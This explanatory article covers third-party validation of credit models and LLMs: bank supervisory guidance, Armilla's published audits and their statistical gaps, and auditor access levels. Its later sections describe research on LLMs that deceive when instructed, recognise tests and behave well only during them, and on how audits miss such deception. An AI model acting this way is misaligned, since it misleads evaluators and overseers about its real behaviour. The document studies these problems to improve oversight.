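# Third-party validation of language models and predictive models: what its risk scores can and cannot certify

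## What third-party validation is and how it is done

In third-party validation, an organisation that neither built nor uses an AI model tests it and reports whether it meets stated claims. A lender may want to know whether a credit-scoring product ranks applicants as well as its vendor advertises. An insurer may want to know how often a chatbot gives wrong answers before agreeing to insure against them. The validator runs tests, calculates metrics such as an error rate, compares each metric with a pass/fail threshold, and writes a report. Some validators also issue a certificate, which is a public statement that a named system met stated requirements at a stated time.

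How much such a report can establish depends a good deal on the kind of model. A predictive model turns structured inputs, such as income and repayment history, into a score, class or forecast that people can later compare with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. After the year, a validator can count the defaults. About 300 would fit the forecasts, but 600 would not. No single default proves the model wrong, but the total is a recorded fact on which two validators should agree.

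A language model (LLM) produces text and often acts through software tools. If a customer asks one to explain a mortgage's early-repayment terms, hundreds of differently worded answers would be acceptable, but a fluent answer may still omit the one condition that matters to this customer. Usually no later event shows whether the answer was acceptable. The validator therefore needs a grader, either a person or another model, to decide whether an answer counts as a failure, so the failure rate depends on the grader as well as on the LLM. Some results can be checked more directly. A programmer can run code that an LLM wrote, and a bank can check whether an LLM agent sent a payment to the right account. Predictive models can also be slow to check, since a forecast about a thirty-year loan may take decades to verify.

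### Who does the testing, and what they call it

Developers test their own models first. They know the models best, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. Customers can test a model on their own cases, but they can miss problems too. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warns that users seldom challenge a model whose results favour them. An outside validator has less of a stake in the result, although the developer may be paying its fee.

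Outside validators are more independent than internal teams but know less about the system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), one lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know both the business and the system better. The study defines a third party fairly loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which read literally would include a colleague from another department.

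People also use other terms inconsistently. In banking, validation examines the model, while internal audit examines whether the bank manages its models rigorously, and auditors generally do not repeat the validators' work. Kim and colleagues instead use "audit" to mean a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and often for compliance. They use "assurance" for a broader check that also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. A buyer offered an "AI audit" therefore has to ask what the auditor will examine. Certification is a further step in which the certifier compares findings with a list of requirements and publishes the verdict, and it need not involve any new test.

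### Origin in bank supervision

Much of the method comes from banks, which have long used models to grant credit, value securities and set aside capital. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance that replaced the OCC's bulletin of 30 May 2000, *Model Validation* (OCC, 2011). Bankers know the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covers model development, use and governance as well as validation, and it addresses model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Misuse matters for outside validators because a sound model can do damage in the wrong setting, and testing the model alone will not reveal this.

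The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC tied it to incentives, competence and influence. Challengers need separation from the developers, pay that rewards criticism, the technical skill to understand the model, and enough authority that someone acts on their findings. An outside firm may well have the right incentives and competence, but influence is harder to secure because the client can accept its findings without acting on them.

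Validation in this tradition has three parts. One is a review of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Reviewers would question a credit model fitted only to boom years, even if it scored well on those years. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs change sharply, which can indicate an unstable model.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with actual events. One form, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The standard example is value-at-risk, a forecast of how much a trading desk might lose. If a bank's model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a day, the bank should see two or three such losses over 250 trading days. Twelve would suggest that the model understates the risk. The two agencies also advised banks to check whether these losses cluster, because the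 count alone can look acceptable even when they all fall in one fortnight.

Ongoing monitoring checks the model while it is in use, as customers, products and markets change. One of its more useful measures is the record of overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside. If overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs revision.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the 2011 text in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the FDIC and the two agencies replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but covers them much more briefly. The older asset figure in the table below comes from *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

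| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A *complex* method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
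| Review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model and its use |
| Serious deficiencies | Tight limits on use, or rejection | The bank considers adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |

Orrick also reads the new text as giving less weight to the validator's independence. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on who the validator reports to. That is defensible, since a separate department can do a poor job. But outsiders usually cannot see how rigorous a review was, although they can see who the validator reports to.

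SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standard, and the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The principles also apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor withholds code, data or method. The bank should understand the model's design and development data, compare its outputs with outcomes and keep monitoring it. Either the bank's own staff or an outside party may carry out the validation. The agencies also concede that "material model risk can remain" after sound modelling and rigorous validation. The 2011 guidance contained much the same concession, so the new text's less strict approach does not explain it.

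A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models are still covered. The validation doctrine that supervisors have refined since 2000 therefore applies to a bank's credit score but not to a generative chatbot that explains the score to a customer. When the agencies issued the guidance, they planned to ask the industry how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

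In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners on "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. Under the framework, controls, including more independent validation, could increase with the consequences of failure. A simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks. The framework does allow for validation that takes account of non-determinism (the same input can yield different outputs) and of outside models that their providers update continuously. These updates are a problem for validators, because the model they tested in May may no longer be the one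 in use in June.

### Who validates, and for what purpose

Several kinds of organisation do this work. Specialist firms sell model testing as their main business. Audit firms have experience checking other people's records and an interest in seeing a profession develop around AI. One of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped to fund Kim and colleagues' study. Insurers test models, or hire someone to test them, before covering losses from the models' errors. Public bodies run their own tests or, like the OCC's examiners, look at how the institutions they supervise control their models. Research evaluators focus on the most capable LLMs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models, names two: METR, which measures how well models carry out AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (covertly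 pursuing aims the developer did not intend).

The Forum gives outside assessment three functions. In *confirmation*, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It may rerun tests, especially those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. It may review the method, for example by asking whether a test of biological weapons capability measures more than general knowledge of microbiology. Or it may examine the whole argument from the evidence to the claim that the model is safe. To rerun tests, the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. A review on paper will miss mistakes made in running the tests.

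In *robustness* work, assessors choose their own methods. They may design new tasks or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. This is the more demanding form of check because a flaw in the developer's method does not automatically carry over. It also depends heavily on the assessors' skill, and a failed attack may show only that they missed a weakness.

The third function, *supplementation*, means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test for internal use. This work is useful, but it is not validation in the sense used here, because the outsider helps produce the developer's evidence rather than judging it. The label "third-party assessment" covers all three functions, so a developer's statement that outside experts took part in testing does not show that any of them checked a claim. The Frontier Model Forum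 notes that the field lacks technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes assessors' results hard to compare.

### An engagement from scope to seal

The validator and client first agree on the version of the system, its intended use and the claims to be tested. A claim such as "the model is accurate" is too vague to test, so a bank might instead claim that "among applicants for personal loans in this country, the observed default rate in each score band lies within one percentage point of the forecast". The validator's finding applies only to the agreed use, so it would not cover the model if the bank later used it to score small businesses.

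The parties then agree on the validator's access, which can range from only querying the model to inspecting its documents, data and code. Developers want to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous capabilities from leaking, and the Forum recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need. The validator has to take on trust anything it cannot see, or leave it out of the assessment.

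The validator then needs test data. Every set of cases comes from some population, called the test distribution, and any statistical result applies to that population. For the credit model, the validator can use past applicants whose repayments are on record, from a period the developer did not use. For the chatbot, someone has to collect or write the questions and decide what an acceptable answer must contain. Much of the judgement in an LLM validation goes into this step.

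The validator then runs its tests. It may measure accuracy on ordinary cases, compare results across groups of people, alter the inputs, try inputs designed to make the model fail, and check the explanations that accompany decisions. It compares each metric with its threshold. In the loan example, a band with a forecast of 4% and an observed rate of 5.2% falls outside the one-point margin, and the validator must then check whether chance could explain the difference. The parties should fix the thresholds before they see any results, so that a client can't change them until the model passes.

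The report sets out the methods, results and limitations, and usually recommends changes. The client decides whether to fix the model, restrict it, drop it or keep using it as it is. If the system passes, the validator may grant a public seal, and an insurer may consider the result when it offers cover. A seal on a website has room for very few of the conditions under which the findings hold, which can take pages to explain in a careful report.

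Kim and colleagues wrote down a procedure of this kind for trained outsiders to follow. The assessor identifies the people in each role, from leaders and developers to end-users and the communities that the system affects, then interviews them about every stage from the original business case to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. A "maturity matrix" follows, in which the assessor rates both the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The whole system then receives one of four final grades:

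1. inadequate access to perform the evaluation;
2. adequate access, but failure to meet baseline industry expectations;
3. compliance with the baseline, but no evidence of best practice;
4. compliance with best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

The first grade, whose wording follows financial auditing, is sensible because it lets an assessor report that the client did not provide enough evidence. A scale from poor to excellent would force the assessor to guess.

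The team tried the procedure on two systems. It interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool that tagged business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and seven people at a public agency about a model for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The interviews revealed problems that a metric would not have shown. The document tool came from business pressure to show activity in AI, with little evidence that it was technically feasible, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user could not find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

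Six practitioners in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure, and most thought it sound and usable. One found it less applicable to general-purpose AI, a category that includes most LLMs. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is early. They carried out both pilots themselves, and they used interviews from the first pilot to help write the matrix they then applied to it. They did not collect the data behind the system, its recorded performance or its documentation in either pilot, so the outcome ratings, the part of the procedure closest to validation, have barely been tested.

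## Three published validations and the figures they report

Armilla AI, which tests AI systems and also sells warranties and insurance on them, published short accounts of several validations in 2024. Three of them illustrate what outsiders usually get to read, though three clients of one firm are weak evidence about the market as a whole. SkyHive's software extracts skills from résumés, Private AI's software finds personal data in documents, and Accend's software uses an LLM to rate how risky a company would be as a customer. Armilla reported good results for all three.

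According to Armilla AI's *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer*, each client receives a comprehensive internal report and a separate one for the client's customers and partners. Armilla AI's *PII Redaction Vendor* (2024) describes the second kind as a "market facing report" for use in sales material. The public accounts are not the full reports, so many of the figures missing from the table below may exist, but a buyer would have to ask the vendor for them. A confidence interval, in the fifth row, is the range of true values that are plausible given the sample.

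| | SkyHive | Private AI | Accend |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Armilla changed | Demographic details, irrelevant text, synonyms for skills | Names, letter case, spelling, scanning errors | Altered or incomplete inputs, repeated runs |
| What it compared | Skill lists before and after; selection rates between groups | Personal data missed, by document type, name and level of corruption | Risk scores and categories across inputs and runs |
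| Published result | 97.5% overlap, 95% accuracy, a 19% fall, an "acceptable" impact ratio | A pass; the client added "less than 1%" missed | A pass, with "slight variation" |
| Sample size | Not given | 109,000 words, from the client | Not given |
| Confidence interval | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Pass threshold | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Model version | Not given | Not given | Not given |

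### Skills from résumés

SkyHive's software reads a résumé and returns a list of skills, which employers can use to screen applicants. Armilla ran a sample of résumés from the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom through the software twice, once with the person's race, gender, age and years of work experience and once without them. The two sets of skills overlapped by 97.5%.

Armilla AI's *SkyHive's Applicant Screening Skills Models Now Verified* (2024) names the measure as intersection over union, which is the number of skills on both lists divided by the number on either:

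$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the first run returns Python, SQL, budgeting and negotiation, and the second returns Python, SQL, budgeting and recruitment. The lists share three skills and contain five distinct skills in total, so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%, although the software replaced only one of the four skills. If the second run drops one skill from a list of 40 and adds none, the overlap is 39/40, or 97.5%.

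An average of 97.5% could come from different patterns. Every résumé might have lost one skill in 40, or 95% of résumés might have kept exactly the same skills while the other 5% lost half of theirs. The second pattern would be far worse for the affected applicants, especially if most of them belonged to one group. The average also doesn't show whether adding the demographic details removed skills or added them.

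Overlap measures consistency, not correctness, so the lists still match if the software misses a skill in both runs. The test also covers only the details that Armilla removed. A résumé with no stated gender may still mention a women's college, and if the software undervalued that résumé in both runs, the overlap would be 100%. The result is decent evidence that explicit demographic details have little effect on the skills extracted, but it does not show that the software is unbiased.

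Armilla also used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists. It takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that keep their order (C) and the pairs that reverse it (D):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four skills make six pairs. If the second run returns the same four skills but swaps Python and SQL at the top, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Intersection over union would still be 100%, because it ignores order. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

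Tau fits this task rather awkwardly. It requires both lists to contain exactly the same items, as *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) points out, and it gives a swap at the top the same weight as one at the bottom. Where SkyHive's lists gained or lost skills, Armilla had to choose a rule, such as comparing only the shared skills, and that choice can change the result. Armilla published neither the rule nor any value of tau.

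In another test, Armilla inserted irrelevant text into the résumés, including "lorem ipsum" filler and passages from old novels, and reported that the software still identified skills with 95% accuracy. It did not explain what counted as accurate. According to its case note, it compared the skills listed for each altered résumé with those listed for the original, so the 95% may only measure how often the software agreed with itself. If so, none of the published figures shows how often SkyHive's software extracts the right skills.

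The weakest result came when Armilla replaced the names of skills with synonyms, which reduced overlap by 19%. If the fall was from a perfect match, about 81% remained. On a list of 20 skills, overlap would be about the same if the software replaced two skills (18/22, or 82%) or lost four (16/20, or 80%). Real applicants are also more likely to make this change than any other, since they choose their own words. The software could miss a skill when someone writes "ledger maintenance" but recognize it when someone else writes "bookkeeping".

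Armilla AI published this result, and called it an area for improvement, in the same announcement that declared the models "Armilla Verified". It deserves credit for that, as does the client, which repeated the figure in its own press release. But without a published threshold, readers cannot tell how large a fall would have prevented a pass.

Armilla also carried out a bias audit modelled on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited every year. The audit covered the 30 most frequently extracted skills and reported an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) "well within the acceptable range", without giving the number. If extracting a skill counts as selecting the candidate, 30 skills should produce 30 sets of ratios, and a single verdict could refer to the average or to the worst of them.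 The acceptable range is also unclear, since the city's rules do not set one. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no particular action after a poor result.

Armilla left out intersectional groups, such as Black women or Asian men, for lack of data. Ratios for small groups are erratic. A worked example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives a ratio of 0.979 for women as a whole and 0.789 for Native American women, but it includes only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule still requires auditors to cover intersectional groups. They may exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and give its size and selection rate.

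Employers, not vendors, have the duty to publish, so Armilla was free to publish less. But an employer could not meet that duty by linking to the SkyHive summary, because the rule requires the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category. Fuller publication is possible, as in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026), where Eightfold, another hiring-software company, presents an audit by the firm BABL AI and promises every number for every group.

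SkyHive also claimed more than Armilla had found. Armilla found "no evidence of bias", a result that depends on how thoroughly it looked. SkyHive (2024) announced that the review "certifies" its models as "free of AI bias". Cornerstone, which bought SkyHive later that year, still had a copy of the announcement online in November 2026. Cornerstone's *Independent Review Certifies SkyHive's Skills Models as Free of AI Bias* describes the models as "now Armilla Verified" but gives no model version or expiry date. By contrast, a New York employer can rely on a bias audit for only one year.

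### Finding personal data

Private AI's software detects names, phone numbers and other personal data so that a company can remove them before sharing a document. It can fail by missing personal data or by deleting harmless words. Recall is the share of the personal data that it finds, and precision is the share of flagged words that are personal data. Armilla AI's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024) lists both but sensibly makes the percentage of missed data the main metric. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a system for removing identifiers from clinical notes, also puts recall first, because a missed identifier is a disclosure. It recommends reporting precision too, which is necessary because software that deleted every word would have perfect recall.

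Armilla reported that the model exceeded its targets in every area but gave neither the targets nor the results. The client's announcement, *Independent Review Certifies Private AI's PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable* (Graciano, 2024), reports that the model misses less than 1% of personal data "as a percentage of total word" on a test set of 109,000 words.

This figure is much less impressive than it looks. Most words in most documents are not personal data, so dividing the misses by all words gives a small number even for poor software. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) published enough counts to calculate both versions for several tools. Its test text had 154,069 tokens (words or parts of words), of which 7,280 were personal data. The table uses the paper's counts for Presidio (Microsoft's detection tool) and ClinicalBERT (a language model adapted to medical text).

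| | Tokens missed | Share of personal data missed | Missed tokens as a share of all tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ClinicalBERT | 474 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Presidio | 1,772 | 24.3% | 1.2% |
| No software at all | 7,280 | 100% | 4.7% |

By Private AI's measure, software that left this text unchanged would score 4.7%. If the company's 109,000 words contained personal data at the same density, about 5,150 of them would be personal, and the software could miss a fifth of those and still satisfy "less than 1%". Its true miss rate may be far lower, and the test set may well contain more personal data per word, but readers cannot determine either from the published figure. Private AI uses the same denominator on its website for a claim of "99.5%+ accuracy", measured on an internal set of 268,000 words. In an earlier white paper, Private AI (2023) compared itself with competitors by the share of all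 personal data missed, which is the figure a buyer needs. Armilla did not define its "missed PII percentage", so the threshold behind the pass could use either denominator.

Private AI supplied some of the test datasets and may have tuned its model on similar documents. Armilla added external datasets and its own, which helps, but it did not publish separate results for them. It also did not say who labelled the personal data in the test documents, which matters because a miss rate leaves out any personal data that the labellers overlooked. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), experts rechecked the ten hospital notes with the largest discrepancies and found 227 identifiers that the original labellers had missed, many of them local abbreviations and building names. One system's recall was 0.847 against the corrected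 labels, compared with 0.958 against the original labels on 100 notes. The drop is probably larger than usual because the notes were chosen for their discrepancies, but incomplete labels will overstate the recall of any system that misses the same identifiers as the labellers.

Armilla also corrupted the text with misspellings and the kind of errors that scanning software makes. It found that performance fell in proportion to the corruption and took this as a sign of "an exceptionally high degree of resilience". But resilience depends on how much performance falls, and a proportional decline can be small or large. With 5% of words corrupted, a model could lose one percentage point of recall or 20 and still be declining in proportion. Armilla also found no significant bias between "demographic names", but readers can't assess this finding because it published neither the groups compared nor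 the differences between them.

*SHIELD* (2026), a study of software for removing identifiers from medical notes, shows what a fuller report would contain. It lists recall for each type of data, with a 95% confidence interval and the number of labelled tokens. One of the LLMs it tested found 99% of the tokens in dates but only 78% of those in ID numbers, with an interval of 73% to 82%. Since dates are common in medical notes, the overall average could be high even if the software left more than a fifth of the ID-number tokens in place.

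### A risk rating from an LLM

Banks and financial technology firms have to check who their business customers are. Accend's system automates part of this work by sorting companies into industries and rating their risk by criteria each client can set. Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) reports "high accuracy" and a pass in all areas. It mentions accuracy scores for the United States and the European Union but does not give them.

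It also leaves unclear what the ratings were checked against. A credit score can be checked against defaults. A rating of business risk could be compared with later fraud or sanctions, but these are rare and can take years to emerge, so the reference was more likely the judgement of human analysts. If so, the accuracy score measures agreement with those analysts, and a reader would want to know how often they agreed with one another. Because the criteria are custom, a good result for one client may not hold for another.

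Armilla ran the system several times and found "slight variation" in how it classified companies. Repeating the runs was good practice, since a single run would have hidden any variation, but "slight" is hard to interpret without a number. If 2% of classifications change between runs, a bank that screens 10,000 companies would get a different answer for 200 of them. Some changes would be harmless, such as a move between two neighbouring industry codes, but a move from high risk to low could let a company skip a closer check. The finding that accuracy stayed high when inputs were "perturbed or incomplete" is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were affected, because a missing phone number and a missing owner's name are not equally serious.

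Passing "all areas" also meant something different for Accend than for Private AI, whose areas included a comparison across demographic names. Armilla published no fairness test for Accend and instead credited the company's governance and security practices with minimising the risk of bias. That may be reasonable for a system that rates companies rather than people, although small companies often have owners whose names and nationalities appear in the file.

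Accend needed the validation for a sales bid because, its co-founder explained, a large financial technology firm had asked for an independent audit. Armilla AI's *KYC Automation Vendor* (2024) includes the same quotation without naming the client, and adds that Armilla "ensured compliance" with OCC 2011-12, the OCC's number for the 2011 guidance on model risk. A test of the vendor's product can supply only part of what that guidance describes, because the institution that uses the model is responsible for ongoing monitoring.

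## What the validator is allowed to see

Most of Armilla's published tests involved changing an input and comparing the outputs, which a validator can do without looking inside the product. Other tests need more access, and the client usually decides how much to give.

With *black-box* access, the validator chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs, often through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability that an LLM assigned to each word of its answer. *White-box* access lets the validator inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it calculates between input and output). A vendor that rents its LLM from another company often has only black-box access itself, so it can't give a validator more than that.

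Besides access to the model, validators need enough queries, records from real use, computing power to run and analyse the tests, and time to follow up odd results. They also need documents, which can reveal problems that no query would, such as a safety filter that staff switch off for one large customer. The right to publish matters to everyone except the client, because without it only the client learns what the validator found.

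### How much each kind of access helps

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the value of access, data and computing power in three audit tasks. The auditor in each task was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and scored on new ones. They varied how much access the probe had to the inside of the audited model, how many queries it received and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, and ran each combination 64 times.

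One task was to estimate a fairness gap, here the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

In this formula, *f(x)* is the prediction for person *x*, and *A* is the person's group. If a lending model gives one group an average score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, designed them to have gaps of different sizes, and let the probe make 4 to 100 queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

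This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs. A New York hiring audit therefore probably loses little if the vendor keeps its code secret, provided that the auditor gets enough cases and the outputs are genuine.

In another task, the outputs might not be genuine, and the probe had to separate honest responses from falsified ones. For example, an auditor might submit an application that a lender's model would reject, and the lender might return the model's decision on a very similar application that it would approve. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of cheating with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the nearest case on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence, and reported the result for that case instead.

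They scored the detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen falsified response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two falsified responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector orders three of the four falsified-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

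With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size, because a bare "yes" contains no sign of which application produced it. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and probe sizes. Adding the hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the calculation) nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. With all of these, average AUROC was still only about 0.69, although the average includes audits with a single query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100, and larger probes rarely helped.

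The simulated developer also used a fairly simple method of cheating. It swapped the input but passed on the internals that the classifier actually computed for the substitute. A more determined developer could fake the internals too. As Goyal and colleagues point out, faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect the fakes.

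The last task was lie detection in four LLMs with publicly available weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the LLM either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if it was a wrong answer that the LLM gave only when told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives average AUROC, with the first figure calculated from the reported gain.

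| | No hidden layers visible | One hidden layer visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 transcripts | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, so a developer could provide most of the benefit without exposing the whole model. With Mistral, however, results kept improving as deeper layers were added, and extra transcripts could make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. An access rule based on tests of one LLM may therefore be wrong for another.

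All these figures are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probe on. When they tried it on other kinds, such as an LLM denying that it knows an answer after the user states a harmful purpose, average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which the LLM picks a different answer under similar pressure, the probe did no better than chance for Llama and Mistral. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse, and more access did the same for some lies. The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when an LLM deceives without one.

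That seriously limits validators, because they most want to catch the lies for which they have no labelled examples. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, then among 10,000 replies that include ten lies it will raise about 500 false alarms.

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, so their exact numbers will not carry over to a commercial credit model. The researchers also needed models whose true fairness gaps and lies they already knew, and a working auditor has no such models. Their broader finding is more likely to apply elsewhere. The access a validator needs depends on the claim being checked, and more data may sometimes substitute for access to the model's internals.

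### When the tested system is not the real one

A client can mislead a validator by choosing which genuine records to share. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women. It has records of 10,000 women's applications and gives the validator 1,000 of them, including 600 approvals. The two groups then appear to have equal approval rates. The validator can prevent this by drawing its own random sample, but it needs a complete list of applications to draw from and a way to check that the list is complete.

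The client can also, even in good faith, supply a version of the system that customers do not use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that leading developers run many models and systems at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may report accurately on the best-behaved of these, while readers take the result as a judgement on the company. Even the same model can behave differently after staff relax a filter, connect a new tool or change the rules that route requests between models.

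An LLM may also behave differently because the input looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and by 2026 it had become a practical problem in testing the most capable LLMs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also from Apollo Research, summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

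Suppose an LLM gives forbidden help in 5% of the relevant conversations, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The validator will measure a failure rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the validator more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

### Checking what is behind the interface

One way validators can check that they tested the system customers use is to compare outputs from the auditors' endpoint and the public one (an endpoint is the address to which programs send requests). An LLM often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the systems differ, but if they are the same, each answer should appear about equally often at both endpoints. If the auditors' endpoint returns "seven" in 400 of 1,000 requests for a random number, and the public endpoint does so in 280 of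 1,000, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Brundage and colleagues recommend statistical signatures of this general kind.

A match between the two endpoints' outputs is weaker evidence than a mismatch. It covers only the prompts that the validator sent, and a developer that recognises the validator's account could route those prompts to a different model. The endpoints could also serve the same LLM with different filters, which ordinary prompts would not trigger. A mismatch does not prove deceit either, since the developer may have updated one endpoint first.

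Attestation gives stronger evidence of identity. A chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. The validator compares that hash with the hash of the model it tested. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so even a harmless update makes the check fail. Attestation also depends on the hardware being trustworthy, which is why Brundage and colleagues' strictest kind of audit includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. They consider attestation at this level a matter for future research. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out evaluations inside sealed areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in production.

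However, attestation cannot detect an LLM that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, because the model has the same weights, and therefore the same hash, in testing and deployment.

Unannounced tests help somewhat more. If the validator sends requests from ordinary customer accounts at times the developer does not know, staff will find it hard to prepare a special version. The LLM may still recognise an artificial prompt, so the test cases need to resemble real use closely. The validator can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internals or its written reasoning, but the lie-detection results suggest that a detector trained on one kind of behaviour may miss another.

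### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use these differences in access to define a scale for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. Each higher level lets an auditor rule out more ways of being wrong. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice |
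| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All model internals, training data, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware supply chain |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody anticipated |

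The main division is between levels 2 and 3. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes and sloppy work, but they assume the company is not trying to deceive them. Only levels 3 and 4 address deception, and in January 2026 the authors thought neither was yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A buyer who reads that a developer "passed an independent audit" should probably assume level 1 unless the auditor states otherwise.

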